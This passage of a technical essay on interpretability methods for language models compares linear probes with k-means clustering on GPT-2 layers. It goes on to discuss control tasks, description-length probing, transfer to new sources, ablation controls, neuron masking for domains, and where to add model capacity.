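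A probe has to be tested on held-out texts because, with 480 vectors of 768 numbers each, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of training labels perfectly, even random ones. Raja and Vats averaged their GPT-2 results over ten random splits. Tsatsos was stricter and held out whole groups of prompts that shared the same alarming words, so the probes couldn't succeed by remembering those words. Tsatsos also standardised the coordinates, a sensible precaution because a few coordinates dominate GPT-2's activations.

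An accuracy score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. If the three domains are equally large, random guessing gives 33 percent. If 400 of the 600 texts are news, always answering "news" gives 67 percent. A classifier trained only on word counts is a harder baseline to beat. Belinkov also recommends an upper bound, such as the accuracy of a model trained specifically for the task.

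Naming the best layer requires a third set of texts, because the highest of 13 scores is partly luck. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of how models keep track of which facts belong together, divides 600 trials into thirds. It trains the probes on one third, chooses the layer on another and reports accuracy on the last. The choice of layer is often still uncertain. It changed with the random seed in 10 of 16 models, and in Tsatsos's 8-billion-parameter Llama model it ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 (counting from 0), depending on which prompts were held out.

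### An example in which the two methods disagree

Extending the earlier example of four invented texts shows how large an unrelated difference has to be before k-means misses the domains. Each text again has two numbers, but now the first depends on domain. It is centred at +1 for news texts and −1 for dialogues, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each domain. The second number is unrelated to domain and is spread evenly from −10 to 10.

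A probe puts its boundary at 0 on the first axis. Each domain's centre is ten standard deviations from this boundary, so the probe almost never makes a mistake.

K-means with two clusters looks for the split with the smallest average squared distance to the cluster centres. If the texts are split by domain, each cluster spans the whole second axis, and that distance is about 33.3. If they are split at 0 on the second axis, it is 9.3, with 8.3 from the second axis and 1.0 from the first. K-means therefore splits the second axis, so each cluster is half news and half dialogue, and purity is 0.5.

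Standardising both coordinates would fix this example, because the second axis would no longer be much longer than the first. But if the whole cloud were rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have the same variance and standardising wouldn't change the clusters. The rotation wouldn't affect the probe, because it can combine coordinates. More clusters would also help, but k-means would need roughly ten to separate the domains.

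The same arithmetic can produce a U-shaped purity curve. In general, k-means splits by domain only if the distance from 0 to each domain's centre is more than half the distance from 0 to either end of the second axis. These are three invented layers, with the standard deviation still at 0.1:

| Layer | Domain centres | Second axis | Purity with two clusters | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
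| Early | −1 and +1 | −1 to 1 | 1.0 | About 100% |
| Middle | −1 and +1 | −10 to 10 | 0.5 | About 100% |
| Late | −8 and +8 | −10 to 10 | 1.0 | About 100% |

Between the early and middle layers, the domains stay in the same positions, and the network only adds a large difference unrelated to domain. Purity can therefore fall without the model losing any information about domain, and Tathe's curve could have this shape even if a probe did equally well at every layer. Raja and Vats's probes for prompt type showed no dip in GPT-2 small, which is consistent with this, although their study is weak evidence.

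### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe might do well because the hidden states represent a property clearly, or because it has memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

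selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

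ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their tags. A probe could guess domain the same way from GPT-2's early layers, where words are also easy to identify.

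Not everyone accepts control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the random tags don't resemble language. "Love", for example, would always be a noun or always a verb. They propose comparing a representation with a simplified version of itself:

gain = information about the label in the full vector − information left after simplification

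In an invented example with three equally common domains, the labels carry 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the full vector removes 1.53 bits and coordinate 447 alone removes 0.50, the other coordinates add 1.03 bits. The choice between the two approaches may matter little in practice, since Belinkov cites later work that found them almost equivalent.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity stayed below zero throughout training for two tasks about sentence structure, because memorising a label for each word was easier than working out the real answer. It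 still rose steadily as the models trained, so changes in selectivity may be more informative than its absolute value.

### Control tasks for whole texts

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The same problem arises with domain, which is a property of a whole text. If every text gets a random label and the test texts are new, nothing the probe memorises in training can help it, so it scores about 33 percent at every layer. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so its curve across layers has the same shape as the accuracy curve. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this for probes on symbol sequences, where accuracy stayed at the baseline in all layers when the labels were shuffled across sequences. Such a control can reveal mistakes such as test texts leaking into the training set, but it can't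 rank layers.

A probe for domain could get high selectivity against random labels by exploiting line breaks or text length. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which overstates what selectivity shows about domain.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better example. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning steps will help a model reach the right answer. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The probes trained on the real labels beat these controls in all 50 cases,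 by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

An experimenter could similarly test the effect of text length by sorting the 600 texts into narrow length bands and shuffling the domain labels within each band. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scored 80 percent and one trained on the real labels scored 95, length alone could account for most of the second probe's accuracy. Repeating the test at every layer would show whether the gap between their scores changes with depth.

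Another control could test whether a probe can identify individual articles. If the collection has five passages per article, each article gets a random label, and the probe is trained on four of its passages and tested on the fifth. High accuracy would mean that splitting passages at random overstates how well the domain probe works. Holding out whole articles avoids this problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same principle to words. Its probes predicted letter counts with over 80 percent accuracy at most layers for words excluded from training, so memorisation can't explain the result.

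### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions require few bits.

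In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, train again on everything sent so far, and continue:

total length = t₁ log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂(probability the current probe gives the correct labels)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of domains. The next table applies the formula to 600 texts from three domains at two invented layers, with code lengths in bits.

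| Labels sent | Texts used for training | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 61–120 | 60 | 18 | 60 |
| 121–300 | 120 | 18 | 90 |
| 301–600 | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 146 | 260 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 951 bits. Layer A's probe learns the domains from far fewer texts than the other layer's probe, so its total code length is much shorter. Comparing only the final probes would not show this difference, because both use 0.05 bits per label in the last block.

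If the receiver had the final probe from the start, sending all 600 labels would take about 30 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder, 116 bits for layer A and 230 for layer B, as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the remainder can serve as an upper bound on the description length of a trained network's parameters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple rule is one a model can learn from few examples.

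Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with the real and random tags from Hewitt and Liang. At the layer of word vectors below the recurrent layers, a neural probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). Description length gave a more sensible result, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. It was also more stable across random seeds. A probe on the first recurrent layer was more accurate than one on the second with one seed and less accurate with another, but its description length was consistently shorter, at about 96 kilobits compared with 115.

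Description length favours ELMo's first recurrent layer, while selectivity favours its second. Selectivity penalises a layer when words are easy to identify from it, and description length doesn't. An experimenter studying domain has the same choice of measures. Description length would show where the domain is easiest to learn by any route, including vocabulary. To find out whether a layer adds anything to vocabulary, the experimenter should compare the layer's description length with the one obtained from word counts.

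Researchers still use the method. For example, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because ordinary probes can do nearly as well on random representations as on real ones.

### Why accuracy near 100 percent can't rank layers

Probe scores of 118 and 119 out of 120 test texts at two layers differ by a single text. Accuracy also doesn't show how far apart the domains are. In the two-axis example, moving the centres from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5 would halve the distance between them, but the boundary would still be five standard deviations from each centre. The probe would make about three mistakes in ten million texts, so measured accuracy would be 100 percent both times.

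In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used linear probes on a model trained on program code to detect whether a word such as "for" was acting as a Python instruction or appeared in a comment, a name or some other role. The median accuracy was 65 percent when the model had random weights, 99.8 percent at the first saved checkpoint of the trained model, and 99.9 percent at the end of training. Wilam concludes that such scores can't be used to rank layers or checkpoints.

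Comparing each layer with shuffled labels doesn't help either, because it shows only that the probe beats chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes to predict which prompts will lead a 70-billion-parameter model into an unusual kind of response. From layer 16 onwards, the real probe beat all 200 shuffled-label versions at every layer tested, and accuracy stayed between 83 and 87 percent from layer 36 to layer 76. The location of the highest point on such a flat curve means little. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) handles this well by marking the range of layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the best. When that range covers nearly the whole network, the paper warns that the peak "is not a per-depth claim".

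Labels that are harder to tell apart can lower a probe's accuracy enough to reveal differences between layers. An experimenter could use political and business news from the same newspaper, which share a format and much of their vocabulary, instead of news and dialogue. This may not be enough, since Wilam tried a harder contrast between two grammatical roles of the same word, and accuracy was again close to 100 percent.

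Reducing the number of training texts is easier. The experimenter trains probes on, say, 6, 15, 30, 60 and 120 texts, draws 50 random sets of each size because results from small samples vary, and plots the average accuracy. If probes reach 90 percent accuracy with 15 texts at one layer but need 120 at another, the domains are easier to learn at the first layer. Hewitt and Liang found that probes needed far fewer sentences to learn parts of speech than to learn random tags, so small training sets also make memorisation less useful.

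### Testing on a source the probe hasn't seen

When all the news texts come from one newspaper, a probe may learn features specific to that newspaper rather than to news in general. The remedy is to train on one source per domain and test on others. For example, a probe could be trained on one newspaper and film dialogues, then tested on a different newspaper and online chats.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how much difference this can make. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the first, middle and last layers of three models. They then tested them on harmful requests from another collection. These are the accuracies in percent:

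| Model | Layer | Same sources | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | First | 94.2 | 24.0 |
| | Middle | 99.7 | 38.4 |
| | Last | 99.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9 | 23.3 |
| | Middle | 99.6 | 31.7 |
| | Last | 99.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1 | 32.5 |
| | Middle | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| | Last | 99.6 | 43.4 |

On the original sources, the middle and last layers score almost the same. On the new source they differ by 3 to 10 points, and which is better depends on the model. The first layer does worst in all three models.

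Wang and colleagues also replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. After the researchers rephrased the altered requests, the probes recognised most as harmless, so phrasing had been an important clue. Simple classifiers based on word counts performed almost as well as the probes on the original sources.

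The low scores on the new source probably exaggerate the failure. That source contains only harmful requests, so a probe that called everything harmless would score 0, not 50. The probe may still rank harmful requests above harmless ones but have its boundary in the wrong place. Tsatsos found, for example, that a threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19 to 34 percent in a new one, even though the probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones more often than not. An experimenter should therefore include new sources for every domain and report AUC as well as accuracy.

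Measuring how well probes from each GPT-2 layer transfer to new sources could test Tathe's explanation of the late layers. If these layers represent meaning and the early ones mostly represent vocabulary, probes trained on the late layers should lose less accuracy. If early and late probes lose the same amount, the recovery in purity may have little to do with meaning. A large loss at every layer would be ambiguous, because online chats and film dialogues might be too different to count as one domain.

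### What clustering shows that a probe doesn't

A probe tests only for the property its labels describe. Belinkov lists this as a basic limitation, because researchers have to choose the property in advance and the available labelled datasets restrict their choice. Clustering can reveal a property that nobody thought to test. If GPT-2's middle layers group texts by length, someone who inspects the clusters has a good chance of noticing, but a domain probe would not reveal the grouping even if it were 99 percent accurate.

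Wilam's study, for example, used clustering as well as probes. It grouped Python's language elements by how many of their most responsive neurons they shared, then compared the purity of each category with its purity under 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The clusters recovered groups such as built-in functions, warnings and exceptions, but not the textbook distinction between statements and expressions. A probe could probably have learned that distinction, but its success wouldn't have shown that the model's neurons are organised mainly by other distinctions.

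Plotting the hidden states with PCA, which uses no labels, also helped Wang and colleagues explain why their probes failed. Harmful requests lay close to the harmless versions with the same structure, and requests from new sources formed separate groups. The largest differences were between sources and styles of phrasing, not between harmful and harmless requests.

Clustering is also less able to learn the task by itself, because it never sees the labels. For this reason, Belinkov places methods without trained parameters at the simple end of the range. Their results still depend on the researcher's choices, such as the use of PCA and the distance threshold.

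Clustering can occasionally find domains that a linear probe misses. Suppose news texts form two tight groups at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and dialogues form two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). K-means with four clusters separates the groups perfectly, but no straight line can put more than three of the four on the correct side. This is unlikely with a handful of groups in 768 dimensions, because some direction nearly always separates the domains.

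The two methods are most useful together, on the same texts and layers. For Tathe's experiment, a probe on the full 768 numbers and another on the 32 that remain after PCA would narrow down the cause of the low purity in layers 3 to 7:

| Probe on 768 numbers | Probe on 32 numbers | Likely reason for low purity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Other differences outweigh domain, or the clustering threshold doesn't suit the layer |
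| Accurate | Inaccurate | PCA discarded the directions that separate the domains |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Domain is hard to read linearly from the averages |

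## Does the model use the domain information found in its layers?

Domains can cluster well in a layer, or be easy for a probe to identify, even if the rest of the network ignores the difference between them. Suppose the domains differ along a direction d, and a neuron in the next block computes u · x, a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector x. If u is at right angles to d, moving x along d leaves u · x unchanged. If this is true of everything in the later blocks that reads x, the domains can be far apart along d and still have almost no effect on the predictions. (A small effect remains because normalisation depends on the vector's length.)

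An experimenter can test whether the model uses the domain information by removing it and checking whether the predictions get worse. Almost any change to a network does some damage, so the experimenter also has to make a random change of the same size and compare the effects.

### Removing information

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests whether a model needs a direction that separates languages by removing it:

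new x = x − ((x − μ) · d) d

Here μ is the average vector and d has length 1. Afterwards, every token's vector has the same component along d, and its components at right angles to d are unchanged.

However, a probe may be able to read a property from several directions. The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear probe, removes the direction it relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. This can remove many directions, which may damage a model regardless of what those directions encode. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this method with removing random directions. In two of three cases, random removal had a bigger effect, so the damage from the 2020 method was not evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed the same comparison.

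Some studies omit the random comparison. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that, without it, its ablations can't rule out a generic effect.

Even an accurate probe may rely mostly on features that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Of the 16 features that best matched the probe's weights, only two were among the 16 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13 to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features changed 6 percent of answers when the features ranked highly only for the probe, and 1 percent when they were chosen at random.

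### Masking neurons for languages and code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, intervened on domains directly in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of four domains. One set covers academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other covers English, Spanish, Chinese and program code.

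They studied the neurons inside the feed-forward networks, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per block. For each set of domains, they

1. averaged the absolute activation of every neuron over the texts of each domain;
2. divided each average by the neuron's total over the four domains, which gives a share of 25 percent if the neuron has no preference;
3. excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages every domain;
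4. masked the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for one domain, setting them to zero in all layers and at every token;
5. measured the damage on all four domains and subtracted the damage from masking equally many random neurons.

Repeating the last two steps for each domain gives a damage matrix, with a row for each set of masked neurons and a column for each domain tested. If every domain depends on its own neurons, the diagonal values are large and the rest are close to zero.

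This is what happened with languages and code. The loss is in nats, and the accuracy in the last row is for mathematics problems written in English.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average rise in loss, masked domain | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average rise in loss, other domains | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |
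| Accuracy points lost in mathematics after masking code | 17.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |

A rise of 1.82 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth of the probability it would give under random masking, and a rise of 3.37 nats means about a twenty-ninth. The largest effect was for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English.

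The neurons for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, while those for English and code were spread evenly across the layers. Since Armstrong and colleagues masked neurons in all layers at once, the matrix doesn't show which layers' neurons the model depends on.

The domains are less cleanly separated than the matrix suggests. Masking the code neurons hardly affected the loss on English text, but it removed much of the ability to solve mathematics problems written in English. Related programming languages also share neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), masking neurons specific to C++ lowered performance in Java by 35.8 percent in one model and 23.6 percent in another.

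### Academic subjects

A linear probe identified the academic subject of a question with over 85 percent accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60 percent. A 60 percent share means that a neuron is 4.5 times as active on one subject as on the average of the other three. About 99 percent of the neurons were less than twice as active.

The numbers only partly support Armstrong and colleagues' description of the damage matrices for subjects as flat. The average damage was 0.121 to 0.181 "accuracy points" on the masked subject and 0.031 to 0.076 on the others. They don't define the unit, but it is probably a fraction, because 0.121 of a percentage point would amount to only one or two questions in a test of about 1,000. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen by 12 to 18 percentage points on the masked subject and by 3 to 8 on the others.

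They also report that damage to the masked subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to the others. This contradicts their averages, which imply a ratio of at least 3.9 for a model with an average of 0.031 on the other subjects. Either way, the masking was somewhat selective, but far less than for languages.

The comparison between subjects and languages has other weaknesses. Armstrong and colleagues measured loss for languages but multiple-choice accuracy for subjects, and used only one random set of neurons as a baseline. Averaging absolute activations also misses any neuron that is strongly positive for one subject and strongly negative for another.

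They attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text consist largely of different tokens, so training adjusts different neurons for each, whereas biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training data to test it. Tathe's three domains would presumably fall between these two cases, because news and dialogue are both in English but differ in form as well as topic.

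### A warning from the pilot

Armstrong and colleagues first ran a pilot with complete multiple-choice prompts. The hidden states of the final token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by the content of the question, so a biology question and a law question could end up together if the model would answer "C" to both. For the main experiment, they removed the answer choices and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the question.

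This grouping isn't surprising, because the model uses the final token's state to predict the next token. Averaging makes this less of a problem for Tathe's experiment, but GPT-2 uses every token's state to predict the token after it, so the clusters in the late layers could partly reflect which words the model predicts next.

### Massive activations as control knobs

By contrast, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that coordinates with extreme values specialise in particular domains (here, academic subjects), and that people can steer a model by adjusting these coordinates.

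A study masked one coordinate at a time, setting it to zero in every layer after the embeddings, and measured accuracy on 50 questions for each of 57 subjects. Masking the coordinate whose loss reduced accuracy most in each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5 to 42.0 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3 to 22.0 percent in Qwen-3-8B. Masking the coordinate ranked hundredth by this measure lowered it by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, respectively.

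Picking the most damaging of thousands of coordinates on only 50 questions exaggerates the drop in accuracy, since each question counts for 2 percentage points. But this exaggeration can't be the main explanation for the drop, because accuracy still fell by 11.4 and 37.6 points when Roh and colleagues instead masked the coordinate with the largest average activation on a separate set of questions.

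More seriously, this damage may have little to do with the subject. Qwen's score of 22 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests the model could no longer answer multiple-choice questions properly at all. In Gemma, coordinate 334 ranks first for both biology and mathematics and reaches about 2,048 on the opening token. That token is the same in every prompt and its activations can't depend on later tokens, so this value contains no information about the subject. Removing such values can still ruin a model's predictions, as Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-13B.

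Coordinate 334 is at best a weak marker of topic. Roh and colleagues point out that it also responds to topic words, with a value of about 147 on "biology", but in one of their biology prompts its value is 131 on "school", 124 on "hydrophobic" and 121 on "the".

Their strongest evidence is a control in which they masked a coordinate of the same rank from a randomly chosen other subject. These are the accuracy points lost in Gemma:

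| Rank by activation | Coordinate from the same subject | Coordinate from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 |

Some of the damage is therefore specific to the subject, but only a few points, and the control leaves out the two highest-ranked coordinates.

Roh and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the hidden states for questions from 14 high-school subjects, and saw clusters by subject at layers 2, 8 and 19. These plots are weak evidence that subjects remain separate throughout the network. The example prompts open with a sentence naming the subject, which alone may produce the clusters, and a t-SNE plot can't show whether the separation is weaker at one layer than at another.

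The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active neurons because removing them damages every domain, while Roh and colleagues started with the most active coordinates. Apart from these most active components, the results are similar. At ranks 3 to 10, a coordinate chosen for a subject did 1.8 to 2.8 times as much damage to that subject as one chosen for another subject. In the neuron study, the reported averages imply a ratio of at least 1.6. Academic subjects seem to depend on partly different components with a lot of overlap, which one group calls flat and the other calls task-specific.

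### Interventions on GPT-2

All the models in these two studies are newer than GPT-2 small and at least ten times as large. Armstrong and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions, and say that their findings may not apply to base models, which include GPT-2. Some evidence suggests that smaller models also have neurons for particular kinds of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) identified neurons that respond to French, Go code or US patent documents. Removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

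The closest experiment on GPT-2 small concerns narrative. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, rated how narrative short texts were across 18 genres, including novels, memoirs, legal contracts and scientific abstracts. They found 2,534 neurons, 6.9 percent of the total, whose activation rose with the rating. They then set these neurons to zero at every token except the first and measured the loss on 394 other texts that people had rated. They excluded the first token to avoid measuring the damage from disrupting its massive activation.

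Removing the neurons raised the loss more for more narrative texts, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Removing ten random sets of the same number of neurons, one set at a time, gave an average correlation of −0.04. Removing 695 autoencoder features gave a correlation of 0.83. GPT-2 small therefore has components that matter more for predicting stories than for predicting contracts or abstracts.

This doesn't yet show that GPT-2 uses domain information. A rank correlation doesn't measure how large the damage was, so tiny increases in the right order would score just as high. One feature's automatic description is "punctuation marks, particularly periods and commas", so some of the effect may come from style or sentence length.

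The random control also doesn't account for the size of the change to the hidden states. Setting a neuron to zero removes its activation multiplied by its output weights. Liu and colleagues chose neurons that are more active on narrative texts, so zeroing them changes the hidden states of those texts more. This larger change probably causes some extra damage regardless of the neurons' function, and random neurons don't share this bias. The same objection applies to the neuron masking by Armstrong and colleagues. A stricter control would scale a random change to the same length for every text, as *Steering the Language Axis* does in its steering experiments.

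Other researchers have steered GPT-2 towards a topic by adding to its hidden states. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used this method to make GPT-2 XL write more about weddings. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) steered GPT-2 small towards three domains and got the best results at layers 7, 8 and 9. If the layers are numbered from 0, these are hidden states 8 to 10, where Tathe's clusters recover. But steering shows only that later blocks respond to an added signal, which may be much stronger than anything the model produces by itself.

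Nobody seems to have run the test needed to follow up Tathe's curve, which is to remove domain information from GPT-2 one layer at a time. An experimenter could find the average token vector for each of the three domains at a given state, leaving out the first token, and remove the two directions that separate these averages. The experimenter would then run the remaining blocks as usual and compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by equally large random changes. A clearly larger rise from removing the domain directions in states 3 to 7 would show that GPT-2 relies on domain information even where its activations cluster poorly by domain. If the rise were no larger, the result would be harder to interpret, because later blocks might recompute the domain from the words.

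### Does a layer with poor clusters need more capacity?

Tathe infers from the purity curve that GPT-2's middle layers are the most likely to benefit from extra capacity. The experiments in *LACE* don't test this, because Tathe expanded only a single projection layer outside GPT-2's blocks.

In one experiment, that layer received frozen GPT-2 embeddings of Wikipedia text, code and chat, one domain after another. It grew from 32 to 34 dimensions and reached 79.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for a layer fixed at 32 and 82.1 percent for one fixed at 128. The new dimensions may have helped only because they were easier to train on the new domain. The layer may not have needed more dimensions, since two are enough to represent the differences between three domain averages.

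Studies of how to distribute capacity across a network's layers have mostly found that it is better placed outside the middle. *Tapered Language Models* (2026) divides a 440-million-parameter model into early, middle and late layers and moves feed-forward width between them without changing the total. Giving the early layers more width worked best, and the placement of the width changed perplexity by more than a point. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that models with a bottleneck in the middle outperform models of uniform width with the same number of parameters, at sizes from 200 million to 3 billion. These results make it harder to assume that the middle layers are short of capacity, though they don't refute Tathe, whose work is about domains that arrive one after another.

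Measurements on a trained model can still help decide where to put capacity. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, measured how much each feed-forward network rearranges the token vectors, assigned width accordingly, and trained models to check the result. Several of these allocations performed better than uniform width. Tathe's inference needs the same kind of test, and the main comparison would be with even placement. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), spreading small trainable additions over all layers usually worked better than concentrating them in the layers that change most during training.

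The earlier proposal was to widen different layers in separate runs. An experimenter could refine it by using purity, corrected for chance, to choose which layers to widen. Adding 2,048 feed-forward neurons to GPT-2 small would increase its parameter count by about 2.5 percent. The experimenter would make separate versions of the model, with the new neurons in the layers with the lowest purity, in those with the highest purity, in random layers, or spread evenly across all layers. If the new neurons' output weights start at zero, every version initially makes the same predictions as the original. The experimenter would then train each version on a sequence of new domains, with several random seeds, and compare the losses.

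If extra neurons helped most in the low-purity layers, that would support Tathe, but the middle layers might benefit for some unrelated reason. Repeating the test with a collection of texts whose purity is lowest at a different depth would check this. If the best place for extra neurons moved to that depth, purity would be a useful guide to where to add capacity. If it stayed in the middle, something other than domain separation would have to explain the benefit.
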